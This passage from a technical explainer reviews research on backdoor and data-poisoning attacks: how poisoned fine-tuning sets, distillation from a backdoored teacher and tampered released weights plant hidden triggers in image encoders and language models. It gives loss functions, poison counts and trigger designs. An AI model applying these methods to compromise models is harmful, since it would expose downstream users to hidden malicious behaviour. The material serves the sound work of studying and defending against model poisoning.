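This formula doesn't hold for repeated attempts on the same prompt if p is the average over all prompts, because some prompts activate the backdoor much more easily than others. In one training run by Hu and colleagues, which used a rare string of characters as the trigger, Pass@1 was 3.96%. The formula predicts a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. If 4% of prompts always activated the backdoor and the rest never did, Pass@1 and Pass@32 would both be 4%. In this run, the prompts that activated it at least once did so in about six of their 32 attempts on average.

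The correct calculation, given in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), applies the formula to each prompt's probability separately and then averages the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the spread of these probabilities determines how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. Two backdoors with the same Pass@1 can therefore have very different Pass@32 scores.

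Pass@32 suits an attacker who can retry one prompt. It may underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who puts the trigger on a web page that 32 agents read while doing unrelated tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of the test prompts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be about 73%, because each attempt would have a new prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this kind of calculation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. To find what they call aggregate risk, they multiply together each query's chance of not producing the behaviour and subtract the product from one. In practice, agents at one company often do similar tasks, and an agent's earlier answers can influence its later ones, so the attempts would be partly dependent.

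Two success rates are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The comparison counted the first as successful if any of 392 answers succeeded, but gave the second only one answer. Baseline and false-activation rates also need to be measured over the same number of attempts. The clean models trained by Hu and colleagues never produced the attacker's command, even over 32 attempts. Among the poisoned models, the highest false-activation rate was 0.06% of individual answers, but 1.0% of prompts when a false activation in any of 32 attempts counted.

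### Errors that mislead readers

A missing baseline is easy to spot because the paper or its abstract gives only one percentage for each attack. Shen and colleagues' abstract gives ASRs on CIFAR10 of 99.62% for the downstream phase, 96.48% for release and 98.89% for pre-training. The lifts over the baseline are 89.62, 86.48 and 41.85 points respectively, so the three phases are not as equally exposed as the ASRs suggest.

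The same three figures also involve different triggers. The downstream and release attacks used a white square, while the pre-training attack used the coloured patch. With a white square, the pre-training attack's ASR on CIFAR10 was 26.49%, below the clean model's 34.75%. The downstream attack also poisoned 50% of the downstream training pictures, while the pre-training attack poisoned 4.5% of the pre-training pictures. A reader has to check the experimental details, which are often in an appendix, for the trigger, its size and the poisoning rate to notice such mismatches.

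Results from one training run can also be far from typical. Training involves random choices, which researchers control with a number called a seed. Hu and colleagues trained most of their poisoned models with three seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company-name trigger, the final Pass@32 averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a single run could have made the attack look either weak or strong.

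Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error, the uncertainty from testing a limited number of inputs, but not the variation between seeds. For a measured rate p and n independent inputs, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 3.1 points for 1,000 prompts. The differences between seeds were much larger. A table without ranges or a trend that makes little sense can suggest that a result comes from a single seed. In single-seed runs by Hu and colleagues, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a Pass@32 of 0.8%, while 2,500 produced 1.4%. They attribute the higher score with fewer poisoned documents to noise.

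Testing too early can make a backdoor look weaker or stronger than it will be in the finished product. With the rare-string trigger, the largest model's average Pass@32 rose from 0.4% after pre-training to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured an ASR of almost 100% right after poisoning, but it declined as clean training continued. Readers can catch this error by checking whether the researchers tested a base model or intermediate checkpoint when users would get a later version.

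Some backdoors can't be measured in a base model. A base model will often continue a harmful text with or without the trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

### Zero activations in 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each and sees no activations. If the true activation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, for prompts like those in the test. But a model that activates on one prompt in 10,000 would still have a 90% chance of passing, and at a million requests a day it would activate about 100 times.

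Jones and colleagues try to forecast such rare failures by estimating how likely each test query is to cause one and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker can break that assumption by sending a trigger that no test query contained.

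What zero activations in 1,000 prompts means also depends on whether the prompts contained the trigger. If they did, the attack success rate for that trigger is probably below 0.3% on similar prompts at that stage of training. If they didn't, the 0.3% limit applies only to the false-activation rate. A backdoor that activates whenever its trigger appears and never otherwise would also produce zero activations on prompts without the trigger.

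The online shop is in this second position because it doesn't know the attacker's phrase. Trying 1,000 guesses would help only if one was right, or close enough to activate the backdoor.

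## Poisoned fine-tuning data: the downstream phase

Downstream attacks succeed most easily because an attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set can write both the input containing the trigger and the answer the model should learn to give.

### How a false label ties the trigger to the target

In the image attack that Shen and colleagues ran, the user trains a small classifier on the features of a clean, publicly released MAE, in 30 passes through the labelled pictures. The attacker has pasted a white square onto some of those pictures and changed their labels to the target class. Training then goes roughly as follows:

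1. The encoder turns each picture into features, and the square changes those features in a similar way whatever the picture shows.
2. The classifier receives dogs, ships and frogs that all have the same label. Their ordinary features point to different classes, so the best predictor of the label is the change that the square causes.
3. Training strengthens the link between that change and the target class until it outweighs the evidence for a dog or a ship.
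4. Pictures without the square lack the change, so the classifier mostly treats them as it would have done anyway.

A linear classifier gives each class k a score and picks the class with the highest one:

score of class k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

Here f(x) is the picture's features, and w_k and b_k are learned in training. If the square adds about the same shift d to every picture's features, it raises the target class's score relative to class k by (w_target − w_k) · d. The backdoor works when this gain exceeds the true class's lead without the square. A strong encoder helps the attacker because the square changes its features clearly and consistently, so the classifier needs few examples to learn that d predicts the target class. Shen and colleagues likewise attribute the attack's success partly to the quality of MAE's features.

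Because the encoder never changes, this backdoor is entirely in the small classifier. A user who discovers the poison can keep the encoder and train a new classifier on clean pictures.

### Half the training set, or 50 pictures

The main results for MAE are close to the maximum on all three datasets.

| Task | ASR | Baseline ASR | Lift (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
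| CIFAR10 | 99.62% | 10.00% | 89.62 | −1.09 |
| CIFAR100 | 98.74% | 1.00% | 97.74 | −4.61 |
| STL10 | 97.40% | 10.00% | 87.40 | −2.42 |

With CAE as the encoder, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.99% and 99.58%, but at a poisoning rate of 50%. On CIFAR10, that means 25,000 mislabelled images, each with a white square covering about 5% of its area, so anyone who looked at a handful of the training images would notice.

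The main results are a poor basis for comparing phases because the downstream attack's high ASR could reflect its default poisoning rate of 50%, compared with 4.5% for the pre-training attack. The 50% rate also probably exaggerates how much the attack reduces clean accuracy, since it leaves the classifier only half as many clean images to learn from.

A test with very few poisoned pictures gives much better evidence that the downstream phase is easy to attack. Shen and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR10 training pictures (0.1%) and shrank the patch to 5 by 5 pixels. The attack success rate was still 89.37%, and they report that the attack worked even with five poisoned pictures. However, the patch is a little unrealistic because they enlarged the pictures from 32 pixels wide to 224, which makes a 5-pixel patch smaller than one original pixel. An attacker who contributed pictures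 at the original size couldn't draw it.

Low poisoning rates were less reliable on STL10. At a rate of 1%, the ASR was 94.67% on CIFAR10 but only 56.23% on STL10. STL10 has 5,000 training pictures, so 1% is again 50 pictures. Fifty poisoned pictures were much more effective in CIFAR10, where they made up only 0.1% of the training data. This may be because the classifier trains for longer on CIFAR10, where thirty passes in batches of 256 give it about 5,900 updates, compared with 600 for STL10.

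### Poison count and poisoning rate in language models

Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of a fine-tuning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed the request. Each training set combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, which contained a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each combination of clean and poisoned data five times. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

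They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the backdoor that switches the answer to German, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest, so the poisoning rate alone would have been a very poor predictor of the ASR. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor. The researchers couldn't find out why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

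Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the fine-tuning results in which the number of poisoned examples required grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the training set. If the number is proportional to log log n, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only about 26%. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same range, so extrapolating from this one to much larger training sets would be unwise.

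Training settings can affect the number of poisoned examples an attack needs more than a hundredfold increase in data does. On sets of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for an 80% attack success rate (ASR) from 20 to 90. A number from one experiment is therefore only a rough guide for a user with different settings.

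Fine-tuning damaged the Llama model's general abilities, but the poison didn't cause this. On a set of easy science questions, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% after training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and to 50% after the same training without poison. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent.

In the online shop's set of 20,000 bought conversations, 50 to 90 poisoned ones would make up 0.25% to 0.45%. An employee who reads 200 of them, chosen at random, has about a 40% chance of opening at least one poisoned conversation if there are 50, and about a 60% chance if there are 90. The employee would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

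### Poison that works only when diluted

In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison fails on its own but works once someone adds clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers, opening each request with the name Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 more, which the ordinary model had written in response to requests that opened with another name or no name. That copy answered 72.0% of everyday questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

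Longer training doesn't explain the change, since training on the poison alone for as many steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as much poison, without clean data, produced at most 4.0% German answers. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

Telling a model to use German slightly changes which numbers it picks when it writes number lists, and a copy of the same model trained on those lists can learn the habit of using German from those changes. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also found the dilution effect in three experiments that don't rely on subliminal learning, so the effect doesn't depend on it.

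| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison without matching clean data | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that have gone out of use since 1838 | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading rule, with a prompt inviting this | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
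| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Classifies patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating result is the weakest of the four. An untrained model already gave harmful or hostile answers to 4.3% of the questions, and the 15.7% is the average of the highest rates that three runs reached during training.

In the German experiment, every poisoned example contains both the name Michael and the number task, so these examples alone don't establish which one goes with the German habit. Training tends to link the habit to the task, which takes up far more of the text. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. This works only if the clean data resembles the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the model gave no German answers. Removing the names also reduced the rate to zero in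 all nine settings they tried.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the behaviour the student learns for prompts with the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The match between the clean and poisoned tasks, q, runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The model doesn't explain everything, because a second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with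 no clean data.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who always included contrasting examples alongside the poison. Each of their Llama training sets had a refused harmful request for every poisoned one, and even their smallest German set had hundreds of ordinary questions with English answers. The models could always learn what to do when the trigger was absent, so more clean data made little difference.

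Their poison was also more direct, because each poisoned answer displayed the behaviour the attacker wanted. In the digit experiment, the attacker had mislabelled digits 0 to 4, and the network almost always classified those digits as 7s when they carried the patch, with or without clean data. It needed clean data only to extend the rule to digits the attacker had never touched. The image attack on MAE and the refund attack on the shop both use direct poison, so neither should depend on dilution with clean data. Indirect poison also needs a minimum count. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists when there were 100,000 clean ones.

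A cautious buyer might test a suspicious batch of bought data by fine-tuning a trial model on it alone and looking for odd behaviour. The German lists would pass that test and then produce a backdoor in the real training run, so the trial should use the full mixture. It isn't known how common the effect is in larger models. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

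### Clean training after the poison

A developer who fine-tunes on poisoned examples usually goes on to further stages of post-training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor through these stages in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 2% of these refusal examples (90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set) by adding an ordinary-sounding trigger sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90%, while the model almost never complied without the trigger.

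Clean preference training then brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero in all the models tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. This happened with both direct preference optimization (DPO) and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores answers with a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their evidence comes from poisoning both stages, which in the preference data means swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appears. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, with DPO:

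| Share of SFT refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

They conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does best to split it between the stages. The comparison is inexact because the percentages refer to two different datasets, so a total of 1.5% doesn't correspond to a fixed number of examples. Poisoned preference data was also very effective on its own.

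The results with PPO are better evidence that part of the first backdoor survives. Poisoning only the SFT data or only the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both gave a strong backdoor in the larger models, though not in Qwen3 1.7B. However, when the researchers ran clean DPO between the two poisoned stages, the later poison no longer revived the SFT backdoor, though the backdoor may still have been in the weights.

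More fine-tuning can have a similar effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's training, it took up to 100,000 clean examples afterwards to reduce the ASR to almost zero. Far fewer are needed if the examples oppose the backdoor's behaviour. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30%. Those examples didn't contain the trigger, but the researchers knew what behaviour to train against.

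A developer with poisoned SFT data therefore has some protection if the later stages are clean. The online shop lacks this protection because it fine-tunes an assistant that has already been through preference training, so the conversations it bought are the last data the model learns from before deployment.

### Backdoors passed on by a teacher model

Many fine-tuning datasets now come from other language models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, using text the teacher generated or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher has a backdoor, the student might acquire it even if no one put a poisoned example in the data.

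Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that this can happen through number sequences. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They then had it continue lists of numbers, with no names or French, and kept about 90,000 of the answers most typical of the teacher. A student model built from the same original model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on those lists.

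On average, the three students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. None did so on prompts with male names or no name. The students had also learned a general rule about female names, since the rate was 20.2% for female names that weren't in the teacher's training data.

Transfer required favorable conditions. Another student, which learned only from the numbers a teacher had written and not from the probabilities, was at 8.5% after 4.5 million lists, down from a peak of 17.0% slightly earlier in training. Transfer also depended on which layers the researchers trained. They present the result as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim that it is common in practice.

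*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found no such transfer from written text. The teacher models refused 98.5% to 100% of requests containing a trigger. Students trained on 3,000 of a teacher's number lists or 3,000 of its ordinary answers refused 1.72% on average, compared with 2.19% for models with no distillation. These sets were very small compared with 4.5 million lists, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of slow transfer that Dubiński and colleagues saw.

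Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions were much less safe, refusing 31% of triggered requests on average and 85.5% in the worst case. Most of these figures come from a single training run each. The students rarely repeated the teacher's refusal word for word, so a search for the exact sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student. Mansurov and colleagues found the backdoor only because they had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal.

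The choice of trigger made a large difference. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six teachers, which had existing types of backdoor, on a clean, widely used instruction set. None of the students had an ASR above 5.7%, even though they matched the teachers' probabilities. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, which meant the instruction set gave the students almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. Backdoors with triggers made of common words passed to students with an ASR of up to about 60%, and Mansurov and colleagues also used a trigger of this type when they measured 85.5%.

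The German backdoor needed only 5,000 poisoned number lists, without probabilities, while the French one needed millions. This is probably because Clarke and colleagues put the trigger in the training prompts, next to numbers from a model instructed to use German. The French-speaking teacher was never given a name while generating its lists, so any trace of its backdoor in them was much fainter.

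If the shop's data vendor used a language model to write the 20,000 conversations, the shop gets only the text, which passes on a backdoor less readily than the model's probabilities do. A company that downloads a large model and distils it into a smaller one by matching probabilities is more exposed. In both cases, it helps to know which model was the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues ran a test with letter counting instead of a backdoor and found that nothing passed to a student built from a different original model. A teacher from another model family should therefore make hidden transfer less likely, but it would not protect against a teacher that writes openly poisoned answers.

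## Altered model weights: the release phase

Unlike someone who poisons a fine-tuning set, an attacker who can change only a model's weights can't choose the label that goes with the trigger, because the user may not have collected labelled data or picked a task yet. But the attacker controls the encoder's features, and every classifier the user later trains will depend on them. If pictures with the trigger produce the same features as a truck, a classifier that recognises trucks will label them as trucks, even if the user's own data is clean. Training a new classifier doesn't help, because the backdoor is in the encoder.

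### Pulling triggered pictures towards a reference picture

*BadEncoder* describes the attack that Shen and colleagues later used on masked image models. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture of the target class, which can come from the web. Call the clean encoder f and the altered copy f′. An ordinary picture is x, the same picture with the trigger is x ⊕ e, and the reference picture is r. The function s is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. With one target class and one reference picture, the attacker adjusts f′ to make this sum as small as possible:

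L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- L₀ = −(average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) over the unlabelled pictures). This term pulls the features of triggered pictures towards those of the reference picture.
- L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r)). This term keeps the reference picture's features where the clean encoder put them.
- L₂ = −(average of s(f′(x), f(x)) over the unlabelled pictures). This term keeps the features of ordinary pictures as they were.

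The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L₁ and L₂ count, and both were 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the reference picture shows a truck. A user's classifier then inherits the backdoor as follows:

1. The user trains the classifier on the features of clean, labelled pictures. Because of L₂, those features are almost the same as the clean encoder's, so the classifier learns almost what it would have learned anyway.
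2. Because of L₁, the reference picture still has the features of a truck, and the classifier labels it a truck.
3. Because of L₀, a dog with the trigger has nearly the same features as the reference picture, so it gets the same label.

Jia, Liu and Gong, who devised the attack, tested what happens without each term. They used an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10 and an STL10 classifier. When they built the classifier on the clean encoder, it was 76.14% accurate on ordinary pictures.

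| Term removed | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| L₀ | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| L₁ | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| L₂ | 9.09% | 50.08% |

Removing L₂, which holds ordinary features in place, ruins both the encoder and the attack. The classifier becomes so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference picture, and the triggered pictures no longer end up in the target class.

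The attack's success depends heavily on the reference picture. Three truck photographs from the web gave attack success rates (ASRs) of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The classifier recognised the first truck and misclassified the other two. An attacker without access to the user's classifier can't check in advance which photographs it will recognise. However, using all three together gave an ASR of 99.24%, so one good picture among them was enough.

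The attacker doesn't need the original training data. When the unlabelled pictures were 10,000 photographs of food, the ASR was still 98.15% on STL10, 93.27% on German road signs and 84.80% on house numbers. Jia and colleagues also altered two released encoders, one from Google and the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The ASR was at least 98.93% for every classifier they trained on these encoders.

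CLIP can also classify pictures without further training, by comparing a picture's features with those of a phrase such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor worked in this setting too, with an ASR of at least 99.82%. The result on house numbers means little, however, because the classifier without a backdoor was right only 11.73% of the time and already put 53.55% of triggered pictures in the target class.

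### Results on masked image models

Shen and colleagues applied the same objective to the public versions of MAE and CAE. They used 1% of ImageNet as the unlabelled pictures, a white square as the trigger and a truck as the reference for all three tasks.

| Model | Task | ASR | Baseline ASR | Lift (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR10 | 96.48% | 10.00% | 86.48 | +2.13 |
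| MAE | CIFAR100 | 67.57% | 1.00% | 66.57 | −0.44 |
| MAE | STL10 | 99.18% | 10.00% | 89.18 | −0.44 |
| CAE | CIFAR10 | 90.01% | 11.68% | 78.33 | −3.36 |
| CAE | CIFAR100 | 66.34% | 0.69% | 65.65 | −5.60 |
| CAE | STL10 | 95.88% | 9.95% | 85.93 | −2.56 |

Both models have their lowest ASR on CIFAR100, probably because of its finer classes. CIFAR100 has pickup trucks, buses, tractors and tanks, but no general truck class. The attack makes the features of triggered pictures similar but not identical to those of the reference picture, and with 100 classes, a small difference is more likely to change the predicted class. Still, the increase of about 66 points shows that the attack largely controls the outcome, even on a task that its reference picture fits poorly.

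The 2.13-point gain in MAE's accuracy on CIFAR10 is probably not real. Shen and colleagues elsewhere report the clean model's accuracy on the same task as 87.73%, and compared with that figure, the tampering lowered accuracy by 0.11 points. CAE's drops in accuracy are larger, but a user would notice them only by comparing the download with a clean copy. Shen and colleagues tried three types of detector, and none caught the release attack.

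### Why tampering failed with masking switched on

When Shen and colleagues kept MAE's usual 75% masking while altering the encoder, the attack failed and the encoder lost much of its usefulness.

| Task | ASR, masking off | ASR, masking on | Accuracy, masking off | Accuracy, masking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.18% | 0.00% | 94.61% | 47.00% |
| CIFAR10 | 96.48% | 27.19% | 87.62% | 46.88% |
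| CIFAR100 | 67.57% | 0.11% | 67.86% | 20.11% |

Their explanation is that masking misaligns the patches. L₁ and L₂ compare the clean and altered encoders' features for the same picture. With masking on, each encoder receives a different random selection of 49 patches and outputs features only for those. The losses may then compare a patch of sky with a patch of wheel. Training the altered encoder to make such mismatched features similar distorts its features for all inputs, much as removing L₂ did in the *BadEncoder* experiment.

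Masking also hides parts of the trigger, but that can't be the main cause. The white square was 50 pixels wide and covered nine whole patches in the bottom right corner. A random mask hides all nine only about 7% of the time. Hiding the trigger also wouldn't halve the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Masking is no defence in the release phase, because the attacker can turn it off while altering the weights and restore it before publishing the model. The user's classifier also works from whole, unmasked images. An attacker who poisons pre-training data cannot turn masking off, because the model's developer runs the training.

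### One altered model, several image tasks

An attacker can prepare one encoder for several tasks by giving each task its own trigger and reference picture. Jia and colleagues did this with attack success rates of 93.35% for road signs and 100% for both house numbers and STL10. The attacker still has to choose the tasks in advance, however. These experiments also trained only the classifier on top of the encoder.

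Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, designed an attack called TransTroj for users who retrain the whole model. They reasoned that a user's data never contains an arbitrary patch like a white square, so nothing in the user's training maintains the link between the patch and the target class. Their attack therefore chooses a trigger that already resembles the target class from the model's point of view:

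1. The attacker averages the clean model's features for ten web pictures of the target class, such as sunflowers. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern over the whole picture that moves any picture's features towards that average. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels.
2. The attacker adjusts the model's weights to bring the features of triggered pictures even closer to the average, while keeping those of ordinary pictures unchanged.

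The average comes from the clean model and stays fixed, so TransTroj doesn't need a separate term like L₁ to keep the reference from changing.

A single sunflower backdoor worked on three tasks that include sunflowers, with ASRs of 100% on CIFAR100, 98.68% on Caltech 101 and 98.79% on Caltech 256. Wang and colleagues also put five backdoors with different target classes into one model and fine-tuned it for five tasks, with ASRs from 98.21% to 99.98%. They call the attack task-agnostic because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user's data. The attacker still has to guess a class that the user's task will include, since a sunflower backdoor can't make a road-sign classifier output "sunflower".

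Wang and colleagues omit the baseline ASR from their results tables, a serious gap for this attack. They choose the trigger because it already moves a clean model's features towards the target class, so it resembles the inherent backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in untampered models. Some of the reported success might therefore occur without any change to the weights. Testing the same trigger on a clean model fine-tuned in the same way would show how much.

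Backdoors are harder to transfer from classification to a different kind of task, such as object detection, where the model draws a box around each object and labels it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, argue that classification backdoors transfer poorly because they link the whole picture, including the background, to the target class, whereas a detector needs a link from the trigger patch itself. Their attack gives the trigger the texture of the target class, because different vision tasks share texture features, and trains the model on the trigger without a background. The aim is to make the user's detector report an object where there is only a trigger.

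### Language models without a target label

Attackers faced the same problem with BERT, the fill-in-the-blank language model. Users added a small classifier to BERT and retrained the whole model for tasks as different as spotting spam and finding names in a text. Two attacks from 2021 did not need a target label.

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's fill-in training on a mixture of clean and altered text. In the altered sentences, they inserted a rare trigger word and replaced the correct answer with a random word. The model learned to produce useless features whenever the trigger appeared, and its errors carried over to whatever task the user chose. They tested ten tasks after full fine-tuning. On clean text, most scores fell by less than 1% relative to a model without the backdoor, and the worst fell by 7.69%. This table gives results for five of the tasks on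 text containing a trigger.

| Task | Clean model's score | Backdoored model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.20 | 51.26 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.06 | 50.54 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (three classes) | 83.92 | 33.02 |
| Finding names | 87.95 | 40.94 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 74.95 | 60.94 |

This attacker can cause errors but can't choose which errors the model makes. The scores on the three classification tasks are close to what a model would get by giving every text the same answer. On another task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the backdoored model never correctly identified a matching pair.

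When Chen and colleagues replaced the correct answers with antonyms instead of random words, the backdoor didn't carry over at all. They suspect this is because a word and its opposite fit into the same sentences, so the model learned little that was wrong from the altered text.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, wanted more control. BERT produces a list of numbers for every token, plus one that classifiers use as a summary of the whole text. Their attack ties each trigger to a fixed summary V, for example one in which every number is 1. It uses a frozen clean copy of the model for comparison:

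- Loss on clean text = Σ (Tᵢ − Tᵢ′)²
- Loss on text with a trigger = (T₀ − V)² + Σ (Tᵢ − Tᵢ′)² over all positions except the summary

T₀ is the altered model's summary, Tᵢ is its output at position i, and Tᵢ′ is the clean copy's output at that position. Each square is the mean squared difference between two lists of numbers. After fine-tuning, the classifier receives nearly the same summary for every text with that trigger, so it gives them all the same label.

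The attacker can't know in advance which label that will be, but can find out by querying the finished product. To reach more labels, Shen, Ji and colleagues planted eight triggers whose summaries were far apart. They split the summary into three blocks and filled each block with either 1 or −1, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. On average, the eight triggers reached 95% of the labels in a four-class news task and 67.8% of those in a nine-class task. With 16 triggers, the nine-class average rose to 82%.

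A version of the attack that altered the output at every position also worked when the task was finding names. Accuracy on the names themselves fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with another. The researchers uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, clearly labelled as such, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious.

### What the user's own training does to an inherited backdoor

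If the user trains only a classifier, the encoder doesn't change, so it keeps its backdoor. The results for MAE and CAE, and most of those in *BadEncoder*, come from this kind of training.

The design of the attack matters much more in full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Wang and colleagues put BadEncoder and TransTroj backdoors into three image models, then fine-tuned each model on six tasks for 20 passes through the data.

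| Model | ASR with BadEncoder, lowest to highest | ASR with TransTroj, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.04% to 81.28% | 98.68% to 100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.81% to 75.14% | 91.47% to 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.06% to 0.41% | 99.36% to 100% |

BadEncoder's attack success rate (ASR) was below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations. On both ResNet-18 and VGG-11, its ASR was highest on a pet-breed task, which had the smallest of the six training sets (3,680 images).

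With ViT, the trigger still seems to have had an effect after fine-tuning, but towards the wrong class, as with the two badly chosen truck photographs, so the low ASR probably doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor. On CIFAR10, BadEncoder's ASR was 9.81% with ResNet-18, about what a clean classifier would score if a tenth of the test pictures belonged to the target class. With ViT it was 0.09%. To score that low on the same test, the model must have misclassified even target-class pictures when they carried the trigger.

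TransTroj's attack success rate (ASR) in CLIP was 100% on CIFAR100 and the two Caltech tasks, whether the user trained nothing or only a classifier. After full fine-tuning, it was 100% on CIFAR100 and 98.85% and 99.11% on the Caltech tasks. Much of this durability comes from the trigger. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary patch as the trigger in a ResNet and kept everything else the same, the ASR after fine-tuning was 68.84% on CIFAR100 and 10.94% and 6.29% on the Caltech tasks.

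Fixed-summary backdoors can also survive full fine-tuning in BERT. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, tested the attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues alongside NeuBA, a similar attack by another group. These are the ASRs for five of their nine tasks:

| Task | Clean model (baseline) | NeuBA | Attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 8.02% | 75.92% | 100.00% |
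| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 9.25% | 11.15% | 99.53% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 30.90% | 87.89% | 100.00% |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.39% | 31.46% | 58.55% |
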